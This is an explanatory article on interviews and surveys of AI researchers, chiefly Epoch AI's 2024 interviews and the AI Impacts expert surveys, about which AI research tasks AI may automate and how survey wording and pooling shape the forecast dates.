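# Interviews and surveys of AI researchers on which research tasks AI will automate

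## The work of AI research and what it means to automate it

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving AI systems, from choosing a question to training and testing a model. Much of it now concerns large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. After further training, they can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Since writing software is a large part of AI research, these models can do some of the work of the people who build them. Since 2016, survey teams and interviewers have asked AI researchers which of their tasks AI will take over, when, and how much faster AI would then improve.

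AI researchers give very different answers about which research tasks AI will automate, partly because of the questions they are asked. "Automating AI research" can mean that a programmer types less code, or that a company no longer needs researchers. Knowing what an AI researcher does helps to tell such meanings apart.

### One project, from hypothesis to hypothesis

Eight researchers and engineers described their working days to Owen, of the AI trends research institute Epoch AI, for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024). Owen arranged their accounts as a loop of creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, which leads to new hypotheses. Throughout, researchers also read other people's work and talk to colleagues. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same stages. Both papers count writing code as part of designing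 an experiment. It is clearer to separate experiment design (deciding which experiment would answer the question, at what scale and against what comparison) from implementation (writing, running and debugging the code), because an AI system may be good at one and poor at the other.

One example of AI research is reducing the computation that attention requires, a project several laboratories have run in some form. Attention is the part of a language model that lets it use earlier text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a score against every earlier token and draws most on those with the highest scores. A text of N tokens needs about N²/2 scores, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many.

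A researcher might suspect that most of those scores are unnecessary. If some layers of the model looked back at only the last w tokens, the number of scores in those layers would fall to roughly N × w, perhaps with little loss of quality. Coming up with hypotheses like this one is called ideation, and research taste is the ability to tell in advance whether one is worth a month of work.

Experiment design comes next, and a poor choice here can produce a wrong answer even when the code is flawless. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares 72 small models that mix full attention with linear attention, another substitute that needs less compute because it compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. General language-modelling scores barely moved as the mix changed, but recall of particular items from earlier in the text improved markedly with more full-attention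 layers. Anyone who had measured only the general scores would have thought the substitute had no drawbacks. Testing only small models can also mislead. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, explained in a post about its M2 model that its small hybrid models had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, and that clear deficits in multi-step reasoning appeared only in larger ones.

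Researchers then have to implement the method. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month implementing and testing variants of sparse attention, which skips most earlier tokens. Another estimated that a fairly complex method takes about five rounds of debugging. Debugging is itself a small research cycle. When a model fails to load, for example, the researcher guesses at a cause, strips the setup down to a single machine to check the guess, and adds the parts back one at a time.

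Large training runs also need labour. Someone has to allocate computing power, launch the jobs and watch for failures. One interviewee kept a big spreadsheet of planned runs, while those who worked on small experiments hardly mentioned this stage. MiniMax's window experiments were at the large end, as the company continued training several variants for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens.

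Researchers then have to interpret the results. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, the model with windows scored 85.6 on a broad knowledge test against 85.5 for full attention, and the two tied on mathematics. On a test that asks for the most common words in a text, both scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens full attention scored 90 and the windowed model 72. The gap could have come from the window itself or from switching to it too late in training. MiniMax leaned towards the second explanation, reasoning that the patterns by which a model retrieves distant text form early and that later training could hardly change them. The company kept full attention in M2.

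Researchers next tried having the model select which earlier passages to use. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a small component that scores blocks of 128 tokens and selects 16 of them, so each token attends to at most 2,048 others, however long the text. In a model with 109 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this roughly matched full attention on most tests and cut the attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4 at a length of one million tokens. Another of their models, switched to this method late in training, still scored within two points of full attention on the word-counting tests at 128,000 tokens. This suggests that the fixed window caused much of the earlier trouble, though the two projects differ in too many other ways to be sure. MiniMax's M3 model now uses the method in 57 of its 60 layers, according to the survey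 *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

Having an AI system write all the code for the window experiment would have saved MiniMax a lot of labour, but it would not have shown the company which test to trust, or at what scale.

### Four meanings of automation

*Assistance* means that a person does the task with an AI's help. For example, the AI completes a function or suggests why a run crashed, and the researcher stays in charge.

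*Full automation of a task* means that AI does it from start to finish with no human labour. Owen gave his interviewees an example that fits the project above, in which AI takes an existing model and its code, replaces the attention with sparse attention, trains the model a little further and reports how well it performs. The hard part is trusting the report. One interviewee asked whether a bad score would mean that the idea was bad or that the AI had made a mistake. If a researcher has to read through the code to find out, the AI has assisted with the task but not fully automated it, however much of the code it wrote.

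*Automation of the whole job* means AI does all the tasks, including ideation, interpretation and whatever new tasks appear once the old ones take little effort. Owen notes that economists who study automation generally find that it proceeds task by task, so an occupation can change a great deal without disappearing.

*Faster overall progress* is an outcome, and a person can accept any of the other three while doubting it. The usual measure is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI improves with AI help than without it.

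Studies differ in which of these meanings they use. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked about systems able to contribute meaningfully to the development of leading models. They deliberately chose a broader definition than an earlier one, which required a system to be able to replace any remote R&D worker at a leading company. A good coding assistant could meet the broader definition, while the earlier one is close to automation of the whole job, so a researcher's answer of "yes, within five years" for one is little evidence of their answer for the other.

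### From time saved to speed

A simple formula connects the speed of single tasks to the speed of the whole. Let a project take one unit of working time, and let AI make a share f of that time s times faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − f. The accelerated part shrinks from f to f/s. The project therefore goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies it to science in general.

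Suppose a modest version of the attention project takes one researcher 100 hours, with 60 spent on implementation and debugging and 40 on choosing the idea, designing the experiment and interpreting the results. Suppose also that AI speeds up only the implementation and debugging.

| Speed of AI-assisted coding and debugging | Hours on these tasks | Hours on all other tasks | Speedup of the project | Share of time on other tasks |
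|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no AI) | 60 | 40 | 1.0× | 40% |
| 2× | 30 | 40 | 1.4× | 57% |
| 10× | 6 | 40 | 2.2× | 87% |
| 100× | 0.6 | 40 | 2.5× | 99% |
| Instant | 0 | 40 | 2.5× | 100% |

Making the coding a hundred times faster instead of ten times saves about five more hours. Keeping it at ten times and halving the other 40 hours saves 20, and makes the project 3.8 times as fast as it was originally. Speeding up the coding alone can never make the project more than 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which here is 2.5. A tenfold speedup would require AI to take on at least 90% of the original working time. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives an example in which literature review and hypothesis generation take up 5% of a project, so making them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

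The value of s must account for the time spent checking the AI's work. If AI writes in one hour what used to take ten, and the researcher then spends four hours checking it, s is 2.

The formula leaves out time spent waiting. If the project in the example also includes 100 hours in which the researcher can do nothing until a training run ends, making coding ten times faster cuts the total from 200 hours to 146, a speedup of 1.4 instead of the 2.2 in the table. A researcher with a second project can work on it during the wait, so the loss in output is smaller than the loss in calendar time, but the first project is still delayed. Faster coding can also lengthen the wait, since it produces more experiments to run on the same machines. MiniMax complained that the computing power needed for a statistically clear result grows astronomically on harder tasks, which is a problem for a project meant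 to save computing power.

The formula also holds the list of tasks fixed, but researchers will change what they do as AI speeds up their work. If an implementation takes an hour instead of a week, a sensible researcher will try ten window sizes instead of one, and may find something better than the original plan would have found. In that case the hours saved understate the gain. But automation also creates new work, and Chan and colleagues expect that people may shift towards verifying that AI systems have designed and run experiments correctly. One of Owen's interviewees warned that the effect on research could be much larger or much smaller than any count of working hours implies. This seems right, because an hour spent choosing the question can determine how useful all the later hours are.

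### Why the limiting tasks matter

This interest stems from the possibility of an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, the larger workforce builds better AI systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

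The table shows what could stall such a loop. If each generation of AI only codes faster than the last, the gains shrink towards nothing, because people still need their 40 hours. The loop can keep accelerating only if AI takes over the tasks that limit research, however many other tasks it does. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, reports that the AI share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, but this figure does not measure how much time went into choosing what to build. In the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one contributor concludes that a milestone such as "superhuman coder" in a scenario of rapid progress has to include whichever coding task is hardest for AI, or reaching it will not bring the speed that the scenario assumes.

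Even if AI did every research task, other limits on the speed of progress would remain. Large training runs can take three months or more. Adding researchers helps only to the extent that the work can be divided into different useful pieces, since making the same discovery twice adds nothing. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses this limit. A few tasks that are hard to automate would not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion, though, if AI took over the rest quickly enough. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

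### Ways of asking researchers

Researchers' opinions are one way to fill that gap, partly because the alternatives are limited. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, mostly cover software engineering and include much less on choosing and ranking ideas. In their paper on measurement, Chan and colleagues also say it is unclear how directly benchmark scores translate into productivity. Questions about the future can't be answered by measurement yet.

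In a *semi-structured interview*, the interviewer brings a fixed list of questions but follows up freely. This is the best way to learn why someone holds a view and what they take a question to mean. Owen's interviewees could explain, for instance, that debugging an explicit error message and debugging a silently wrong result are different problems. Interviews cannot establish how common a view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. People who accept such an invitation probably find the subject more pressing than those who ignore it. The analysis also involved judgement. The first author developed the themes from the transcripts, and for some of the counts an AI system, Claude, sorted each participant into a category, with "unsure" as an option. Percentages of working time given in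 conversation are also rough guesses, as Owen says of his own. He suggests recording researchers' screens to get real figures.

A *mass survey* asks hundreds or thousands of people the same questions. It can show how widely opinions vary, whether groups differ, and whether answers change from year to year, but it can rarely show the reasoning behind them. A large sample also doesn't stop answers from depending on how a question is worded. Owen reviewed earlier surveys and found that predictions of how long it would take to fully automate AI researchers' work ranged from years to centuries, and noted that different phrasings of the question had produced different results.

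A *forecasting panel* asks a chosen group to estimate the probability of events that have a clear test and date, often over repeated rounds. Some panels include superforecasters, people who have been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments and are usually not AI specialists. Organisers can ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of much faster progress if AI has already matched human engineers on some test. The great advantage of panels is that their forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, though this doesn't yet help with a question about 2040. It is also hard to write a question about research taste that has a clear test.

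In a *workshop*, participants argue with one another, often over a scenario that the organisers have prepared. This can bring out objections that a questionnaire would miss, for example when someone who assumes that computing power will be plentiful is sitting next to the person who allocates it. But participants hear each other before they answer, so agreement among twenty of them does not amount to twenty independent opinions, and a written summary may not record who gave way.

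## The large surveys of published AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The longest-running mass survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the combined answers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098.

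Only a few of the questions concern AI research itself. They cover when machines could do the job of an "AI researcher", when they will reach milestones such as fine-tuning a language model, and whether human-level machines would speed up technological progress. The survey therefore shows more about when researchers expect the whole job to be automated than about which parts will be automated first. These questions also have the same format as the headline questions, so whatever distorts the headline dates probably distorts these answers too.

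| Round | Answers analysed | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 100 years away (median answer) | – |
| August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rounds are no longer current, but they have the most published detail. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) first reported the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2022 and 2023 dates in the table come from the later journal version by Korzekwa and others. Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round, probably because of rounding. The 2016 figure for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). It is not part of the same series as the other dates because it is the median of individual answers, while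 they come from a pooled curve.

The predicted date by which AI could do every task moved 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024. Thirteen years of that shift occurred between August 2022 and October 2023, a period that included OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already found a median estimate of even odds by 2040–2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075, so earlier polls do not extend this shift into a steady trend.

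### Who answers, and which questions they see

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and wrote to everyone whose address it could find, around 20,000 people. About 15% of them answered. For the 2024 round it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. It then removed the answers of people it had invited by mistake, nearly a quarter of the total, which left 1,580.

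In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey method, Grace describes how the team tries to get more people to reply. Respondents receive an advance notice, several reminders and a payment, which was $50 in 2023. In 2022 the first email brought replies from 8–9% of those contacted, and the reminders raised this to about 17%. The invitation gives the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people who worry about AI have no special reason to open it. The team also tested the questions on people who talked aloud while answering, to check how they understood the wording.

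Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire. Software assigns most questions at random to between 5% and 50% of respondents, which lets the team ask more questions without making the survey longer for each person. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, but a question assigned to 5% of them went to only about 140 people.

Random assignment also makes the survey useful for studying wording. When asked when an event will happen, half of the respondents name the years by which it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half give a probability for each of three time spans, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, which is the fixed-years framing. Each respondent keeps the same framing throughout. Because the framing is assigned at random, a large difference between the halves must come from the question rather than the people.

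### From three guesses to one date

Each respondent supplies three points. For example, a respondent might give machines a 10% chance of mastering every task within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. Respondents don't give probabilities for the years between, so the analysts fit a smooth curve to the three points and use it to estimate the missing probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) examined this procedure for AI Impacts, using the 2023 data, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

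The original analysts used the Gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, which can match two points exactly but generally not a third. In one bad case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the Gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points. This hardly changed the pooled result, so the poor fits look like a minor problem.

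The pooling matters more. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to the event happening by year t, the pooled probability is the plain average over all n respondents:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The published "50% date" is the year in which F(t) reaches one half, even if no respondent gives even odds for that year. If one researcher gives 5% for 2080 and another gives 95%, the average is 50%. Adamczewski found a similar split in answers to the question about all occupations, with one large cluster of respondents near zero and another near certainty for 2080 and 2100. The date of 2116 therefore reflects disagreement among respondents more than a typical opinion.

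Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of automating all occupations was roughly 784,000, because a few people entered enormous numbers, while the median was 70. Taking the median probability at each year is a reasonable alternative. Compared with averaging the probabilities, it moves the low-probability dates later and the high-probability dates earlier. Adamczewski found the same pattern for the "AI researcher" question. He prefers the median but says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

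A single date also doesn't show how slowly some of the pooled curves rise. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the curve for all tasks reached 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. The curve for all occupations reached 80% in 2843.

### What the researchers said about their own work

The survey defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents should consider only whether this is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt the machines. The listed occupations include AI researcher, truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson. Automation must cover the whole job, so a system that wrote all the code for the attention project but needed a person to choose which test to trust would not qualify.

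According to AI Impacts, the expected date for this occupation moved a quarter of a century earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, though the surveys were only fourteen months apart. This suggests that the earlier answers had little basis, or that events in those months persuaded many researchers that their work was easier to automate than they had thought. Respondents also skipped this question more often than any other in 2023. About 10% of those asked for a number of years left it blank, compared with an average of 4% across the ordinary questions. They may have found it hardest to predict a date for their own job.

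Answers to the question about when machines will do every task better than people give a second, indirect estimate of when AI research will be automated. Every task includes every AI research task, so a consistent forecaster must place the automation of AI research no later than the automation of all tasks. The 2024 round therefore implies at least a 50% chance that AI can do all the tasks of AI research by 2042, and the date could be much earlier if research is automated before other work, such as plumbing. AI Impacts did not ask the question in that form, and the respondents may not have noticed the implication.

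The milestones are much narrower. In October 2023 the pooled answers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to fine-tune a large language model (train an existing model further for some purpose), and similar odds that it could build a payment processing website. Both now seem within reach. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes leading companies as close to handing over the execution of AI research work altogether. Nobody seems to have formally tested AI on the tasks as the survey worded them, but the researchers were, if anything, too cautious. Success on these two milestones does little to confirm the date for the whole job, since both are mostly implementation and don't require research taste.

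Respondents also judged how AI would affect the speed of progress. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of machines mastering every task, and an 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years. They were less impressed by the argument for an intelligence explosion:

| Is the intelligence explosion argument broadly correct? (2016) | Share of respondents |
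|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

These two results are compatible. A researcher can expect machines to transform technology over a generation while doubting that a feedback loop would do it in a few years. But the first question covers only the period after machines can do everything. According to the argument for an intelligence explosion, acceleration begins earlier, when AI can do AI research and perhaps not much else. Someone who accepts the argument might expect most of the acceleration to be over before that period begins. The answers also predate large language models, so they are best read as a record of early opinion.

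### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The survey's strangest result is the gap between its two headline dates, which is easiest to see in the individual answers from 2023, before any fitting or pooling. The middle column shows the median answer, and the outer columns show the 15th and 85th percentiles, so about 70% of answers fell between them.

| Question in 2023 | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
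|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance: every task | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance: every occupation | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance within 20 years: every task | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 20 years: every occupation | 0% | 2% | 30% |

The gap appears in both framings, so the pooling method did not cause it. Differences between the respondents did not cause it either, because they were randomly assigned to the questions.

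The first definition covers every task, including deciding which research project to run, so the gap is hard to explain by saying that a job is more than a bundle of tasks. As Grace and colleagues pointed out, a machine that meets the first definition seems already to meet the second, or to be close to it. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, thezvi wrote that if both dates were right, AI systems would do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two human generations while some occupations still could not be automated. He doubted that the respondents had pictured such a world.

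Only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Those asked about occupations could allow for a war or a collapse of research funding. This difference probably explains a little of the gap, but it cannot explain much. If a disruption always prevented full automation and the questions were otherwise equivalent, respondents would have to think a disruption about 93% likely for the chance within 20 years to fall from 30% to 2%. Medians do not multiply exactly, but no plausible correction would change the conclusion.

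The order of the questions is a better candidate explanation for the gap. Respondents who get the occupations version are asked about several particular jobs before they are asked about all occupations. Someone who has just thought about what a surgeon does may be more aware of the obstacles than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of tasks that AI already does. The word "occupation" may also bring to mind licences, employers and customers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Both explanations fit the direction of the gap. Asking about all occupations first would help to test whether question order contributes to it.

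Portfolio reports that AI Impacts, which ran the 2024 round, still finds it unclear why the gap is so large and thinks the different definitions and wording may contribute. The gap shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024, mainly because the predicted date for occupations came forward faster. We would expect this if people who had treated full automation as a distant, abstract idea were starting to think about it concretely, but a change in who answers could also produce it.

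Adamczewski proposes treating the two questions as two wordings of the same one and giving their answers equal weight. With his other changes, the 2023 data then give a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also shows that the middle half of respondents gave anything from 1% to 60% for 2048. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2024 preprint on this round, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of these gave only the earlier one, for tasks, and none gave only the later one. Part of his reason for combining the answers is to make such selective reporting harder. But if the two answers contradict each other, a date halfway between them is not obviously closer to the truth than either, and Adamczewski claims only moderate confidence in combining them.

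The problem is worse for AI research because "AI researcher" is in the block about occupations. Whatever pushes the date for all occupations back by decades has probably pushed back the date for AI researchers too. That date therefore probably leans late as a measure of when researchers expect AI to take over their work, and the indirect answer from the question about tasks deserves some weight.

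### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The second effect of wording is smaller but easier to measure. In 2023, respondents asked when machines would have a 50% chance of mastering every task gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability within 20 years put it at 30%, and reached 50% only when asked about 40 years.

The effect also appears in forecasts about nearer, more familiar events. For retail salespeople, respondents who were given the year 2043 gave a median probability of 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

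No explanation has been established. Asking for a year may suggest that the event will happen and leave only the timing open, whereas asking for a probability may make it easy to answer 0%. Many respondents did, and the median chance given for automating every occupation within ten years was exactly zero. The time spans offered could also matter, since a respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may treat 40 years as a natural place for "perhaps".

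The published date of 2047 combines answers to the two framings, and the reports of the earlier rounds did not show the headline results for each separately. Averaging over two wordings is better than relying on one, and AI Impacts keeps several wordings in the survey because it knows that answers depend on them. But a survey with a single framing could report a date decades away from 2047 even if no researcher had changed their mind. Differences in framing probably explain some of the wide range of dates that Owen found in earlier surveys.

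### How far to trust the answers

Critics of these surveys usually complain that 85–90% of the people invited did not reply. In a comment under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results, a reader called lilly suspected that researchers with few worries about AI had not opened the survey and would have answered differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the related worry that surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Either bias would probably make the forecast dates earlier than those the whole invited group would have given, because people who take advanced AI seriously, whether they fear it or look forward to it, probably expect it sooner than those who ignore the subject.

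Grace has a fairly strong reply to the narrower charge about risk. The response rate, around 10%, matches what an analysis of 199 other surveys would predict for a mailing to more than 20,000 people. Of those who answered any question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so the questions about human extinction did not make many people quit. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see at most three pages without responding. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had hardly thought about that impact gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

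Most of these tests concern the answers on risk, however, and there is less evidence on the dates, which could be biased even if the risk estimates are not. The team looked up the backgrounds of many non-respondents in 2023 and found that people who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to reply. Members of this group who did reply expected machines to master every task sooner, so a more representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date, not a later one as the critics suspect. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited.

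A more important gap for questions about AI research is that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The report on the 2024 round says this is because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. These people see the most advanced systems first and use them on AI research every day. No test of participation bias among published authors can correct for people who were never on the list. The survey is useful as a measure of opinion in the published field, but it is not a reliable guide to what the people automating the work think.

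Critics have also objected to particular questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the question on extinction was framed. The forecast dates are, if anything, more open to this criticism, because they moved by decades with the wording, while the median answers on extinction stayed at 5% or 10% across several wordings. Grace lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions first among the survey's serious weaknesses.

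The shift to earlier forecast dates between rounds is better supported than any single date. AI Impacts has kept nearly all the questions the same since 2016, so any constant effect of wording will mostly cancel out in comparisons between rounds. The main complication is that the 2023 round drew on six venues, while earlier rounds used two. Grace reports that the wider sample gave similar answers on existential risk, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether the change in sample affected the dates.

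Another objection is that being good at research does not make someone good at forecasting, and very few AI researchers have had to track the accuracy of their predictions. The survey team largely concedes this. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* quotes the team's warning that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth". Grace adds that predictions so far apart must be fairly inaccurate on average, however accurate the group's combined judgement may be. The table above supports her point. If the right answer for every task were 20 years, the respondents at the 15th and 85th percentiles would have missed it by 13 and 30 years.

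She defends the survey by arguing that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate AI is already guessing at a date, and thousands of informed guesses are often better than one unstated guess. This is a good reason to run the survey, but only weak support for planning around 2042. The answers were also 21 months old when they came out.

Researchers also differ about what AI can already do, so forecasting skill cannot explain all of their disagreement. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would be able to speed up its own development with little human help. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% said it already could, and 35% said it would take between three and 25 years.

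## Epoch AI's 2024 interviews on tasks and working time

AI Impacts' surveys give dates for the automation of an AI researcher's whole job but cannot explain them. The interviews that Owen published for Epoch AI in August 2024 cover its individual tasks. Owen asked eight people what they did at work, which of those tasks AI might take over within five years, and how much of their time two kinds of AI agent would save. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, running code and using other tools. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, funded the study.

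### Eight people, about an hour each

Owen looked for researchers and engineers who had published at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, or who had similar experience. He wanted people who had designed new architectures or algorithms, improved models after their main training, or helped develop large models. He found them through their papers, existing professional contacts and recommendations.

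Three of the eight worked at large industry laboratories or had recently left one. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Half had helped develop language models at leading laboratories or leading open-source models. Two described their jobs as mainly management. This is a good spread for such a small group, but one person changing their mind would shift any count by an eighth. Owen thinks eight interviews can suggest which opinions are more prevalent, but that seems optimistic. The counts below are better read as a record of which views exist and why people hold them.

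The interview plan set aside 10–20 minutes for discussing a typical working day, another 10–20 for predictions, and 20–40 for the two sample tasks. Interviewers asked an open-ended question about whether any of the participants' tasks were particularly suited to automation in the next five years, why, and what the effects would be. Participants did not have to give probabilities, and most stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions and were describing the most likely scenario.

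Owen then used thematic analysis, a standard method for interview transcripts. He looked for recurring themes in the answers to each question, labelled each participant's answers by theme, and went back over the material to include the follow-up questions. The resulting counts need some care because if four people named an obstacle, the other four may not have thought of it in the time they had.

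### Quick ideas and slow code

Participants broadly described their research as a cycle of hypotheses, experiments and results. Owen divided this work into eight kinds and used participants' comments to judge how easily AI could take over each one.

| Kind of work | Example | Ease of automation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
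| Detailed planning | Turning an idea into an experiment | Unclear | Participants disagreed about how formulaic it is |
| Prototype engineering | Writing a first working version | Easier | Coding assistants will probably keep improving |
| Performance engineering | Making existing code faster | Unclear | Opinions differed on AI's reasoning and reliability |
| Debugging | Reproducing an error and fixing it | Easier | A fix is easy to check |
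| Organising large training runs | Dividing computing power among jobs | Unclear | Training data leaves out many of the details |
| Monitoring training runs | Spotting a fault in the cluster | Easier | Often repetitive, though mistakes may be costly |
| Analysing results | Working out why a model behaves as it does | Harder | Needs reliable reasoning about new situations |

High-level planning covers ideation and research taste, detailed planning is experiment design, and implementation consists of debugging and the two kinds of engineering. Seven participants also mentioned reading other people's work, and six mentioned talking to colleagues.

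Performance engineering is not among the easier tasks, even though anyone can see whether a program has become faster. One participant's work helps explain why, since they had to reverse-engineer the design of AI chips to write faster code for them, and research papers rarely contain this knowledge. Detailed planning is unclear for a different reason. Advisors already hand ideas to junior researchers to carry out, but participants disagreed about whether AI could take the junior researcher's role.

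In the interviews, the time a task took was a poor guide to its importance. Six of the eight researchers stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are very important to a project, but their descriptions suggest that this work takes little dedicated time. One explained that the first decisions matter so much because a dull topic spoils all the work that follows. All eight described engineering and debugging as both important and slow.

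The two versions of Owen's (2024) study differ on how far this applies to senior people. The shorter web version, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, describes engineering as a core part of the work in all cases, even as people became more senior. The full report describes it as core in "most cases" and says the more senior participants spent less time on it as they moved into management. The full report is probably more reliable. One participant observed that people in AI who do no engineering themselves almost always manage people who do. If so, slow engineering would still delay a senior researcher's projects, but someone else would spend the hours on it.

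Nobody measured these hours. Owen admits that it is unclear how to quantify the time spent on planning, because planning overlaps with reading and with designing experiments. A researcher who has a good idea while fixing a bug will probably remember that time as debugging. It is therefore more certain that planning is vital than that it is quick.

Owen proposed recording researchers' screens as a remedy, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has since tried this with software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports how developers spent their time on 74 programming jobs, based on recordings that METR's researchers watched and labelled. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and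 reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more. The developers were not AI researchers, and the tools are now old, but the trial shows that a breakdown of working time can go out of date as soon as people adopt a new tool.

AI research still lacks such data. Chan and colleagues propose automatic time tracking at AI companies, with software that has yet to be built. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a standard database of American occupations, divides the work into over sixty tasks, a much finer division than Owen's. It rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are the authors' own judgement, which they call quite subjective.

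### Predictions for the next five years

All eight participants expected automation in the next five years to centre on implementation. They disagreed about how far it would go.

Two interviewees expected agents to write the code and run the experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. One of them imagined people talking to a huge model that managed the code base, ran the experiments and perhaps looked after the next big training run. Based on how the two said they spent their time, such agents could do at least half of their current work.

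Four interviewees expected AI assistance to keep improving and be useful, but thought AI would fully automate few tasks. Some pictured a program that checks code for common mistakes, or a better version of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

The other two interviewees expected only a modest effect on research. One doubted that a system trained to predict the next token would learn to extract a simple truth from messy data, the ability they thought AI would need to have a large effect on research.

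Owen describes six participants as optimistic about automating AI research and six as mostly expecting assistance rather than full automation. Four people with views in the middle are included in both counts, so quoting either count alone would misrepresent the participants as a whole.

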